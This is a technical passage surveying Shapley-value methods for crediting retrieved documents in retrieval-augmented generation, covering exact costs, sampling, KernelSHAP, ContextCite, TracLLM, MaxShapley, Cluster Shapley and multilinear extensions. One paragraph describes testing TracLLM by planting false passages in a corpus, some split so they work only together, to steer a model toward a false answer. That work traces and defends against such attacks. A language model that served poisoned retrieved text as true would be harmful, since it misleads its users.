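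Beta Shapley has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that control the weight on each coalition size. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising $\alpha$ shifts weight toward small coalitions, and raising $\beta$ moves the score toward leave-one-out. With Beta(4,1), each of the three copies in the example scores 4 and C scores 2, for a total of 14. Beta(4,1) is suitable for finding which sources contain useful information, but it is a poor guide to which ones are safe to delete.

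Whether Beta Shapley helps with retrieved documents is less clear. In Nematov and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, a version estimated from 100 samples found 56% to 66% of the most damaging documents, only slightly more than leave-one-out. However, the test measures damage to the full set of documents, which may disadvantage a score that favors small coalitions.

Wang and Jia proposed Data Banzhaf after they found that rankings changed almost completely from one training run to the next. They define a score's safety margin as the smallest disturbance to the utilities that could reverse the order of two sources, considering only pairs that the true utilities clearly separate at every coalition size. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. The table of weights suggests why. With ten sources, the Shapley value gives the empty coalition 126 times as much weight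 as any one coalition of four, so an error in the utility of a single source on its own can greatly distort that source's score. The Banzhaf value gives all 512 coalitions equal weight, which limits the effect of any one error.

The safety margin describes the worst possible pattern of errors, so Banzhaf may not be the steadiest score in a particular system. Scoring retrieved documents also avoids the retraining noise that Wang and Jia studied.

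### The cost of exact scores

The formula for exact Shapley values uses the utility of every coalition. Ten documents have 3.6 million arrival orders, but those orders share the same 1,024 coalitions, so the system can evaluate each coalition once and store the result. The stored utilities also give the Banzhaf value and every other semivalue with almost no extra computation.

Each additional document doubles the number of evaluations. Twenty documents require 1,048,576 evaluations, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. At one second per evaluation, a single answer takes 17 minutes to evaluate with ten documents and 12 days with twenty. With ten websites and a validation set of 250 questions, the system has to produce 256,000 answers.

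Nematov and colleagues could compute exact values because they limited each question to ten documents. Even so, 100 questions from each of two datasets required about 205,000 evaluations per model. For training data, each evaluation requires training a model on a different subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values from random samples of arrival orders.

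## Estimating Shapley values with fewer model calls

The exact formula uses every coalition, so its cost doubles with each extra document. Estimators evaluate only a sample of coalitions, from a few dozen to a few thousand, and work with any utility function. (Patel and colleagues instead chose a utility function whose exact Shapley values are cheap to compute.)

### Sampling arrival orders

The Shapley value is an average over all arrival orders, so it can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of them. The experimenter shuffles the sources, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the utility, and repeats. A source's estimated score is the mean of its recorded changes. With $n$ sources, each order takes about $n$ evaluations. The changes within an order always add up to $U(N)$, so the estimated scores do too.

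In the three-source example, A adds either 6 points or nothing, with equal probability. After $M$ orders, its estimated score has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.95 for ten orders and 0.3 for 100. C's estimate is exact after one order because C always adds 2 points. Overlapping sources therefore need the most orders for an accurate estimate.

Chen and colleagues give a worst-case bound. If the utility lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate is within

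$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the exact value. For ten sources, 50 orders and 95% probability, this allows an error of $0.49B$, almost half the range. Guaranteeing $0.1B$ would take about 1,200 orders, or 12,000 evaluations, although ten sources have only 1,024 coalitions. Actual errors can be much smaller. In the three-source example, 50 orders give A a standard error of 0.42, while the bound allows an error of 3.5.

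Chen and colleagues can sample 50 orders because they use a small neural network, with 3 million parameters, instead of the language model. This adds a second error of up to twice the network's largest error on any coalition, and sampling more orders does not reduce it.

Ghorbani and Zou shorten each order instead. Once the utility comes within a set tolerance of $U(N)$, their method stops and gives the remaining sources zero for that order. In the order A, C, B, the utility reaches 8 after C, so B correctly gets zero without another evaluation. The method assumes that no later source would change the utility. Suppose we add a false page F, which spoils the author's name unless both A and B contradict it. In the order A, C, F, B, the utility goes from 6 to 8, down to 2 and back to 8. Truncation stops after C and gives F and B zero instead of −6 and 6, so it can miss the harm a source does.

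Another refinement is to run each sampled order backward as well, so that if A arrives before B in one order, it arrives after B in the other. The order A, B, C gives A 6 points and B none, while C, B, A gives B 6 points and A none. Averaging the two orders gives A 3 points, B 3 and C 2, which are the exact Shapley values. One pair of orders is always enough when sources interact only two at a time, but it is not enough if we add source D, the third copy of the author's name. The order A, B, D, C and its reverse give A and D 3 points each and B none, because B is never the first copy to arrive. All three should get 2, so the estimate needs more pairs.

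### KernelSHAP: fitting a line to the utilities

When an experimenter samples orders, each evaluation helps to score at most two sources, the one that has just arrived and the one that arrives next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every evaluation for all the sources. It pretends that each source adds a fixed number of points to any coalition, and looks for the numbers that best predict the measured utilities. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, write the exact version as

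$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(U(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n-2}{|S|-1}},$$

with the condition that the scores $\phi_i$ sum to $U(N)$. The sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones. With ten sources, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The scores that minimize this sum are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of coalitions and minimizes the sum over those.

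In the three-source example, all the weights equal 1 and the best scores are 3, 3 and 2, which are correct. But these scores predict the utilities badly, giving {A} 3 points instead of 6 and {A, C} 5 points instead of 8. The errors balance out when the sum includes every coalition, but they may not in a small sample. If the sample contains only {A} and {A, C}, the scores 6, 0 and 2 fit perfectly but wrongly give B no value.

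The usual remedy is to evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other sources. Adding {B, C} and {B} to the sample brings the scores back to 3, 3 and 2. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that this pairing improves KernelSHAP's estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues explained why it works so well by showing that KernelSHAP with pairing produces exactly the same scores as a more complicated model with a separate term for each pair of sources, provided the sample is large enough to fit that model.

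Terms for groups of three can improve the estimates further, but they require more evaluations. With ten sources, the regression would have 175 coefficients, so it would need more than 175 evaluations. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the time to solve the regression also grows with the square of the number of terms. With a language model, though, the evaluations will usually take far longer than solving the regression. Fumagalli and colleagues tested their method mostly on tables and images. Three-way terms often helped when there were few features, but the gains were modest with 60 or more.

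### ContextCite: assuming that few sources matter

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for prompts with so many sentences that even one evaluation per sentence costs too much. The procedure has four steps:

1. Include each sentence with probability one half, independently of the others.
2. Record the probability $p$ that the model assigns to its original response, and convert it to $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This quantity can take any value, whereas a line fitted to $p$ itself could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.
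3. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model to the results with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The coefficients are the scores.

Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 evaluations, but LASSO often can if only a few of the coefficients matter. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and LASSO fit well with 32 evaluations. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that few source sentences mattered for news summaries and Natural Questions answers. A report that combines facts from dozens of pages would probably need many more evaluations.

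Without the penalty, and with unlimited samples, ContextCite would give each source its Banzhaf value rather than its Shapley value. A source's Banzhaf value is the average utility of the coalitions that include it minus the average utility of those that don't, with utility measured here on the converted scale. ContextCite's scores therefore need not sum to the total utility.

A linear model cannot represent sources that repeat or depend on each other. For A and B, the best linear fit assigns 3 points to each, so it predicts a loss of 3 if one is removed, but the actual loss is zero. Two documents that earn 1 point together and nothing separately get half a point each, so the fit predicts a loss of 0.5 if one is removed, but the actual loss is 1. Exact Shapley values give the same wrong predictions if one uses them to predict the loss from removing a source.

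In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this kind have no accuracy guarantee for modern models. They propose a method whose number of evaluations depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. The method's accuracy guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt are gradually masked, and the method needs access to the model's gradients. They tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It estimates only the output after each single deletion, so scores based on its estimates are leave-one-out scores, and A and B would still get about zero.

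Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with AttriBoT on Llama 3 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B. ContextCite was best at predicting the effect of removing random sets of passages, while AttriBoT was best at finding the one passage whose removal does the most damage. AttriBoT's result is expected, since it approximates leave-one-out.

### How close the estimates come

Nematov and colleagues tested the estimators on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. Each question came with five relevant documents, four that were on the same topic but didn't help, and one that was unrelated. The researchers used Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, and compared estimates from 32, 64 and 100 evaluations with the exact Shapley values.

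With 100 evaluations, KernelSHAP and ContextCite scores correlated with the exact values at more than 0.95. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of documents, exceeded 0.6 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on BioASQ, so the methods ordered at least 80% and 85% of pairs, respectively, as the exact values did. Most disagreements were probably between documents with similar scores. Truncated sampling did worse. Without truncation, 32 evaluations cover about three arrival orders of ten documents, and 100 cover about eleven.

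The second experiment is the joint-removal test from the previous section, which measures how many of the most damaging documents each method ranks at the top. The results below are for Mistral 7B and sets of three documents. Choosing at random would score 0.30.

| Method | Evaluations | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 32 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
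| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Truncated orders | 32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Truncated orders | 100 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The two regression methods came close to exact Shapley with a tenth of the evaluations. KernelSHAP scored 0.75 on Natural Questions with 64 evaluations, slightly higher than with 100 evaluations. For Llama 8B and sets of two documents, ContextCite beat exact Shapley by 0.82 to 0.79. Differences of two or three points probably mean little with 100 questions.

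Exact Shapley scored between 0.70 and 0.82 across all models, datasets and set sizes. Nematov and colleagues attribute the shortfall to dependencies between documents, which they examine separately with constructed questions. The example with three copies of the author's name shows how this can happen. Among pairs of sources, removing C and any one copy does the most damage, a loss of 2 points. Removing two copies loses nothing, because the third still names the author. Among sets of three, removing all the copies and leaving C does the most damage, a loss of 6 points. C therefore belongs in the worst set of two but not in the worst set of three. No fixed ranking can get both right, however many evaluations it uses, because its top three always include its top two.

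These models are small and no longer current. The number of evaluations does not depend on model size, so the same budgets are possible with a larger model. But a stronger model may combine documents in ways that a linear model fits less well.

### Reusing the same evaluations

An unlucky sample can still distort KernelSHAP's scores. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* describes RAG-E, an auditing tool that tries to reduce this problem without extra model calls. It evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and stores the results, then runs KernelSHAP 200 times, each time on a different random subset of them, and averages the scores.

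RAG-E uses ten evaluations per document, or evaluates every coalition if that takes fewer. Ten documents therefore need 100 evaluations, the largest budget in Nematov and colleagues' tests. Twenty need 200, whereas evaluating every coalition would take more than a million. Five documents have only 32 coalitions, fewer than the 50 evaluations allowed, so RAG-E computes their Shapley values exactly.

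RAG-E tests the sampler on 200 questions with five passages each. With 20 evaluations, the sampler's scores were significantly closer to the exact values than those of ordinary KernelSHAP. However, 20 evaluations already cover most of the 32 coalitions, so the test is weak evidence for how the sampler performs with ten or twenty documents, where the rule covers only a small fraction. The improvement also may not matter much in practice. When the text was masked in order of importance to measure how quickly the answer became improbable, both methods scored 0.71 and exact Shapley scored 0.72.

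### Searching long prompts

Ten evaluations per source is still a lot for a prompt with hundreds of passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search first. To find the five of 200 passages most responsible for an answer, it splits the text into eight groups of 25 and estimates a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the best five groups, cuts each in half, scores the ten halves, and repeats until each remaining group is a single passage. With 20 sampled orders per round, this takes at most about 1,160 evaluations, compared with 4,000 for sampling orders of all 200 passages. The prompts also get shorter each round. If a passage that supports the answer shares a group with one that contradicts it, their effects can cancel out, and the method may discard both.

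TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of a group's marginal contributions, because when an answer requires two facts, each fact adds little in the orders where it comes first, which lowers its overall average. It repeats the search with leave-one-out and with a score for each group on its own, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores. These changes help to find responsible passages, but the results are no longer Shapley values and don't sum to the total utility, so they would be a poor basis for dividing a payment.

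Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by planting false passages in a corpus, five for each question, and retrieving 50 passages per question. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TracLLM found 89% of the planted passages. Shapley sampling with ten orders took about as long and found 82%. With 20 orders it also found 89% but took 304 seconds per answer instead of 144. Leave-one-out found only 24%, because when one planted passage was removed, the others still supported the false answer. TracLLM saves more time on longer prompts. In a similar test on stories averaging 18,000 words, Shapley sampling with 20 orders took 71 minutes per answer and TracLLM took 11.

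A much simpler method, which puts each passage in the prompt alone and measures how probable the answer is, did almost as well on the planted passages. This amounts to scoring each source by its contribution to the empty coalition. The method found 87% of the planted passages in under two seconds, since each one was generally enough to produce the false answer. Wang and colleagues then split the attack between two passages that worked only together, and used GPT-4o-mini as the model. In two versions of this test, the simple method found 14% and 36% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

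## Utility functions that make exact Shapley values cheap

Estimators such as KernelSHAP run the model on many coalitions because they assume very little about how sources combine. Under the stronger assumption that every coalition's utility can be calculated from scores for single sources, the model only has to score each source once, and a short formula then gives the exact Shapley values. However, these values are exact only for the chosen utility function, which may describe the real system badly.

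### Nearest-neighbor Shapley

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives such a formula for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new case by finding the $K$ most similar training examples and counting their labels. The researchers found it while working on a market for medical records, in which patients would share what a buyer paid to train a model on their data.

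Lyu and colleagues adapted the same utility function to retrieval-augmented generation. Documents replace the training examples, and the retriever's ranking replaces similarity. The language model writes a separate answer from each document. Let $u_i$ be the score of the answer from the document at rank $i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The additive top-K utility of a coalition is the average score of its $K$ highest-ranked documents:

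$$U(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} u_{\alpha_k(S)},$$

where $\alpha_k(S)$ is the document that ranks $k$th among those in $S$. The Shapley values of $n$ documents then follow one after another, starting from the lowest-ranked:

$$\phi_n = \frac{u_n}{\max(K,n)}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{u_i - u_{i+1}}{\max(K,i)}.$$

Suppose the system answers from one passage ($K=1$) and the retriever ranks three. Passage 1 gives a wrong answer, and passages 2 and 3 give right ones. Passage 3 is worth $1/3$, and so is passage 2, because it has the same score. Passage 1 is worth $1/3 + (0-1)/1 = -2/3$. With all three passages available, the system answers from passage 1 and gets the question wrong, so their combined utility is zero, which equals the sum of the three values.

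Averaging over arrival orders gives the same result. Passage 1 does no harm if it arrives first, but in the other two thirds of the orders it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Leave-one-out gives −1 to passage 1 and zero to the other two, because the system answers from passage 1 whether or not the others are present.

The formula comes from comparing documents $i$ and $i+1$, which are adjacent in the ranking. Adding either one to a coalition puts it in the same position and pushes out the same document, so the utilities differ by $(u_i - u_{i+1})/K$. If the coalition already contains $K$ higher-ranked documents, neither one reaches the top $K$ and the utilities are equal. In a random arrival order, the chance that fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ higher-ranked documents have already arrived is $K/i$, or 1 if $i$ is at most $K$. Multiplying the difference by this chance gives the second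 term of the formula.

For 250 validation questions with 50 retrieved pages each, the model writes 12,500 short answers. The remaining computation is sorting and addition, and the additivity axiom lets the operator average the scores over the questions. Jia and colleagues valued datasets of up to ten million training examples, and their exact method was up to about a thousand times faster than sampling arrival orders. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reports that some researchers now consider this method the most practical way to value large datasets. *TokenShapley*, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, combines Shapley values with nearest-neighbor search to trace single words of an answer, such as names and years.

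The model does not have to read the whole corpus either. If the scores $u_i$ lie between 0 and 1, a document ranked $i$-th, outside the top $K$, has a value between $-1/i$ and $1/i$. An operator who can tolerate an error of 0.01 on each question can therefore stop after the first hundred documents.

Scoring whole websites takes more computation than scoring single pages. If each website counts as one source with several pages, the number of steps in Jia and colleagues' exact method grows as $M^K$, where $M$ is the number of websites. With 50 websites and $K=10$, that is on the order of $10^{17}$ steps. Adding up page scores does not give the same result. If passages 2 and 3 came from one website, their separate scores would sum to $2/3$, but the website's score as a single source would be $1/2$. The number of steps also grows on the order of $n^K$ if higher-ranked documents count for more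 than lower-ranked ones.

The utility function divides by $K$ even when a coalition contains fewer than $K$ documents, so with $K=10$, a single page that gives the right answer has a utility of only 0.1. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide by the number of items actually used instead. The computation takes about as long, and the new scores were better for finding mislabeled training examples in most of the datasets they tested. In the three-passage example with $K=2$, the change lowers the value of passage 1 from $-1/6$ to $-1/3$, because adding a wrong passage to a coalition with fewer than $K$ passages can now reduce the average.

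A more serious limitation is that the additive top-K utility scores documents separately, whereas most systems put all the retrieved documents into one prompt. The two documents about the weather in Savrak would each get zero, because neither answers the question alone. With $K=3$, sources A, B and C score 6, 6 and 2 separately, so the utility of the full set is their average, 4.67, although an answer that combines the facts scores 8. The Shapley values would be 2 each for A and B and 0.67 for C. The utility also rewards repetition, since a second copy of the author's name gets as much credit as the first.

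It fits Lyu and colleagues' own system better, because the model there answers from each page separately. But the system then takes a majority vote, while the utility is the share of pages that give the right answer. If that share falls from seven in ten to six in ten, the utility drops by 0.1 but the vote comes out the same. A site can therefore earn credit even if removing it never changes the system's answer.

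### MaxShapley: support for key points

Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley for answers that combine several documents. Their method starts from the finished answer, which a language model splits into key points, dropping any that repeat each other. One test question asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held. The answer has two key points: Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, and she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. The model then rates how well each source supports each point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support. If $v_{ij}$ is the rating of source $i$ on point $j$, and $w_j$ is the importance of that point, the utility of a coalition is

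$$U(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij}.$$

Because of the additivity axiom, each key point can be treated as a separate game. Take one point that sources X, Y and Z support with ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The method cuts the scale at these ratings and divides each part equally among the sources that reach it:

| Part of the scale | Sources that reach it | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | X, Y and Z | 0.067 |
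| 0.2 to 0.6 | X and Y | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | X | 0.3 |

X gets 0.57, Y gets 0.27 and Z gets 0.07, which sum to 0.9 before rounding. Dividing each part equally among the sources that share it is correct because the first of them to arrive adds the whole part, and each is equally likely to be first. The same rule gives sources A, B and C Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2.

With 20 sources and five key points, the model makes 100 ratings, and computing the Shapley values from them takes almost no time. Exact Shapley values for an arbitrary utility function would require evaluating more than a million coalitions. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the method's token use grew in proportion to the number of sources, while KernelSHAP's grew faster.

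They tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue (another collection of questions that need several facts) and 95 from MS MARCO. Each question came with six sources. Two people relabeled the sources for relevance because the original labels were unreliable, and they agreed on 85% to 92% of the labels before discussing the rest. The main measure was the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources in both of two lists divided by the number in either. If two sources are relevant and a method's top two include only one of them, the index is $1/3$.

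MaxShapley reached a Jaccard index of 0.88 on MuSiQue with the small model GPT-4.1 nano, using 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar result. The exact values came from a different utility function, based on a judge model's grades.

Patel and colleagues also compared the full rankings with those from exact Shapley values. Kendall's tau was at least 0.49 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so the methods put at least roughly three quarters of the pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. On MS MARCO, where the texts sometimes confused even people, tau was between 0.26 and 0.49. KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match these correlations on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and four times as many on MS MARCO.

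MaxShapley computes exact Shapley values for its own utility function, so the gaps in these rankings come from different definitions of a good outcome, not from estimation error. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact Shapley values based on the judge's scores did, probably in part because the judge sometimes graded equivalent answers differently.

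The ratings depend partly on the order of the sources. In a test on 30 MuSiQue questions, the Jaccard index was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first in the prompt, so Patel and colleagues shuffled the sources before each call. In tests on 30 questions per dataset, omitting the step that drops repeated key points raised the index on MuSiQue from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered it slightly on the other two datasets. On all 2,417 answerable MuSiQue development questions, the index averaged just above 0.70, with worse results for questions that needed three or more facts in sequence.

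MaxShapley measures whether a source supports the answer, but the model may not have used that source. If training alone would let the model answer that Shirley Temple was Chief of Protocol, a page stating the fact still gets full credit, even though deleting the page would not change the answer. This may be acceptable for dividing a payment, but it would not show an auditor where the answer came from.

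A source can also get credit for supporting a false claim. If the system answers that Tolkien wrote *Old Rambling House*, only the false page supports that key point, so it gets all the credit. No source can get a negative score, because adding a source never lowers the maximum. Scores also depend on how the answer is split into key points. The two documents about Savrak share the credit if the capital's name and the city's weather are separate points, but both may get low ratings if the only point is that the weather in the capital is sunny.

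A second source that fully supports a point takes half the credit from the first, so corroboration doesn't increase the total. Patel and colleagues suggest a variant in which each additional source adds a fraction $\lambda$ of what the first one adds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, X, Y and Z would get 0.73, 0.43 and 0.13, for a total of 1.3. This makes sense if the sources are independent, but ten copies of one news agency report would together get 5.5 times the credit of the original alone. The operator would have to remove copies first or cap the bonus.

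The method can only detect overlap among the sources that it rates. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) also divides answers into distinct facts or pieces of commentary that several publishers may carry. It studies answers to 1,974 search queries about one heavily covered news episode. Judged only against the articles retrieved for a single query, most of the cited facts appeared to come from just one article, so a publisher could get full credit for a fact that many others had also reported.

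### Cluster Shapley: grouping similar documents

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, keep an arbitrary utility function and reduce the number of sources instead. Their method, Cluster Shapley, assumes that documents with similar content deserve similar scores. It has four steps:

1. Extract what each document says about the question, and convert it to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
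2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are farther apart than a chosen distance $\epsilon$. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.
3. Join the documents in each group into one long document, and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its documents.

With $m$ groups, the model has to write and grade summaries for $2^m - 1$ combinations. The Shapley values are exact for the groups but usually approximate for the documents. They are also exact for the documents if each document has its own group, but then the method saves no computation.

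Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested it on Amazon reviews, with two questions about each of 24 products. For each question, the system retrieved eight reviews. GPT-4o summarized each of the 255 possible combinations, then graded each summary four times, from 0 to 10, on how well it covered the relevant information. Computing the exact Shapley values this way cost about $1.30 per question.

One question was about the quality of a wireless controller. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the eight reviews formed six groups, so 63 combinations were enough. Two reviews that praised the low price and gave little detail about quality had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53. Cluster Shapley put them in one group and gave each a value of 0.58. The mean error over all eight reviews was 0.04.

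That was a favorable case. The table shows the average over all 48 questions, along with two simple rules that need only the full summary. They divide the summary's grade among the reviews, either equally or in proportion to how closely each review matches the question. The average exact value was 1.08.

| Method | Share of the 255 evaluations | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
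| Equal split | about 0% | 0.33 | 158% |
| Split by relevance | about 0% | 0.34 | 32% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon = 0.70$ | 2% | 0.23 | 26% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon = 0.50$ | 18% | 0.19 | 21% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon = 0.20$ | 60% | 0.09 | 12% |
| Cluster Shapley, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 73% | 0.05 | 9% |

Cluster Shapley is most useful when very few evaluations are possible. Its error was then around 0.2, while KernelSHAP and the sampling methods had errors above 0.4. Those errors are larger than that of an equal split, which takes almost no computation. Beyond about 150 evaluations, Cluster Shapley lost its advantage because most groups contained a single review. Reducing its error to about a tenth of the average value still took 60% of the evaluations needed for exact scores.

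Short product reviews often repeat each other, which probably helps a method based on grouping. For larger sets of documents, one can sample the orders in which the groups arrive. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tried this with 30 documents, but had to simulate the utilities because computing exact values was infeasible.

The grouping can also distort scores when it misses a copy. Suppose A, B and D all name the author, but D's wording is different enough to put it in a separate group. D then gets 3 points while A and B get 1.5 each, although all three should get 2. A publisher could therefore gain by rewording a widely available fact.

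The opposite mistake is to group documents that deserve different scores. A page that names Frank Herbert as the author of *Old Rambling House* and an otherwise identical page that names Tolkien would probably have very similar embeddings. If they were grouped together, they would get the same score, even under a correctness utility that gave one a positive value and the other a negative one.

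## Weights learned from the multilinear extension

Nearest-neighbor Shapley, MaxShapley and Cluster Shapley all divide credit among sources. Lyu and colleagues instead chose which sources a system should keep by looking for the subset of the corpus with the highest utility on a validation set. To avoid comparing all $2^M$ subsets of $M$ documents, they replaced the yes-or-no choice about each document with a probability of keeping it, between 0 and 1, which an optimizer can adjust in small steps.

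The function they optimize is the multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Suppose a system includes each source $i$ with its own probability $w_i$, independently of the others. The multilinear extension is the expected utility:

$$\tilde{U}(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} U(S) \prod_{i \in S} w_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - w_i).$$

The two products together give the probability that the system includes exactly the sources in $S$. (Lyu and colleagues' printed formula has a misprint here: both products run over the sources outside $S$, but the first should run over the sources in $S$.)

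In the three-source example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the weights of A, B and C. The author's name is missing only when A and B are both absent, which happens with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The expected utility is therefore

$$\tilde{U} = 6(a + b - ab) + 2c.$$

With all weights at one half, this comes to 5.5 points. If every weight is 0 or 1, each source is certain to be excluded or included, so the formula gives the utility of an ordinary coalition.

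### How the slopes relate to the earlier scores

The slope of $\tilde{U}$ in one weight measures how fast the expected utility rises as that weight rises. It equals the expected utility with the source certainly present minus the expected utility with it certainly absent. Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, write it as an average of marginal contributions,

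$$\frac{\partial \tilde{U}}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big]\, P(S),$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability that $S$ is the set of other sources present. In the example, the slopes are $6(1-b)$ for A, $6(1-a)$ for B and 2 for C. Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley are these slopes at different weights:

| Weights | A | B | C | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
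| All equal to 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Leave-one-out |
| All equal to ½ | 3 | 3 | 2 | Banzhaf |
| All equal to $t$, averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Shapley |

When all the weights equal $t$, a source's slope is the average that Kwon and Zou's formula gives for an inclusion probability of $t$. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*, had already derived the Banzhaf value as the slope at weights of one half. The Shapley value is the average slope as all the weights rise together from 0 to 1. A's slope along this path is $6(1-t)$, so its Shapley value is 3. The expected utility rises from $U(\emptyset)$ to $U(N)$ along the path, and each source's Shapley value is its part of that rise, so the Shapley values sum to $U(N)-U(\emptyset)$.

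Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use this path to estimate Shapley values for the input features of prediction models. They estimate the slopes at 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of $t$ and average them with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for the area under a curve. The two ends need no sampling, because the slope at $t=0$ is what the source adds to the empty coalition and the slope at $t=1$ is its leave-one-out score. With only three values of $t$, the rule would be

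$$\phi_i \approx \tfrac{1}{6}\big(\text{contribution alone} + 4 \times \text{Banzhaf} + \text{leave-one-out}\big).$$

For one of three copies of the author's name, Simpson's rule gives $(6 + 4 \times 1.5 + 0)/6 = 2$, the exact Shapley value. The rule is exact for cubic curves, so three points are enough whenever no more than four sources interact at once.

### Keeping the weights that maximize utility

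Lyu and colleagues use the slopes only to adjust the weights. They start every weight at 0.5, then many times over compute all the slopes and move each weight by an amount proportional to its slope. If a step would take a weight below 0 or above 1, they stop it at that limit. They use the final weights as the scores. This procedure is called gradient ascent because the list of slopes is the gradient.

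The maximum of $6(a+b-ab)+2c$ is 8, reached only when $c=1$ and at least one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. When $a=1$, B's weight has no effect, so $b=0$, $b=0.37$ and $b=1$ are equally good.

Each weight is best read as a decision to keep or drop a source, given what the system does with the others. The weights can't be shares of credit. Source B has the same information as A, yet one optimal solution gives B a weight of 0 and another gives it 1. Source C, whose fact is worth 2 points, gets a weight of 1 and would get the same weight if the fact were worth 0.02 points. A source that lowers the expected utility gets 0, no matter by how much.

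With the other weights fixed, the expected utility is linear in $w_i$, so we can always move $w_i$ to one of its endpoints, 0 or 1, without lowering the utility. Doing this for each weight in turn leaves every weight at 0 or 1. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proves the general result that a multilinear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. The best weights therefore do no better than the best subset, and allowing probabilities only makes the search easier.

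When several solutions are equally good, the starting point can determine which one is found. From $a=b=0.5$, both weights rise to 1 and the system keeps both copies. From $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, with small steps, A's weight reaches 1 when B's is only about 0.11. B's slope is then zero, so its weight stays there. An operator who drops every source below 0.5 would delete B, which does no harm as long as A remains.

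Gradient ascent can also stop at a poor solution. Bian and colleagues note that a closely related problem is not concave, so its surface can have several peaks, and they can guarantee only a point where no small change helps. Suppose source R earns 6 points whenever it is present, regardless of the other sources, while three other sources earn 10 points only when all three are present and R is absent. If every weight starts at 0.5, the slope is 4.75 for R and 1.25 for each of the other three. With small steps, R's weight reaches 1 first, and the other three slopes are then zero. The search ends with 6 points, although dropping R and keeping the other three would earn 10.

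Bian and colleagues maximize the multilinear extension too, but they add an entropy term that rewards weights near one half. A parameter $T$, the temperature, controls how much this term counts. At the best solution, each weight satisfies

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i/T}},$$

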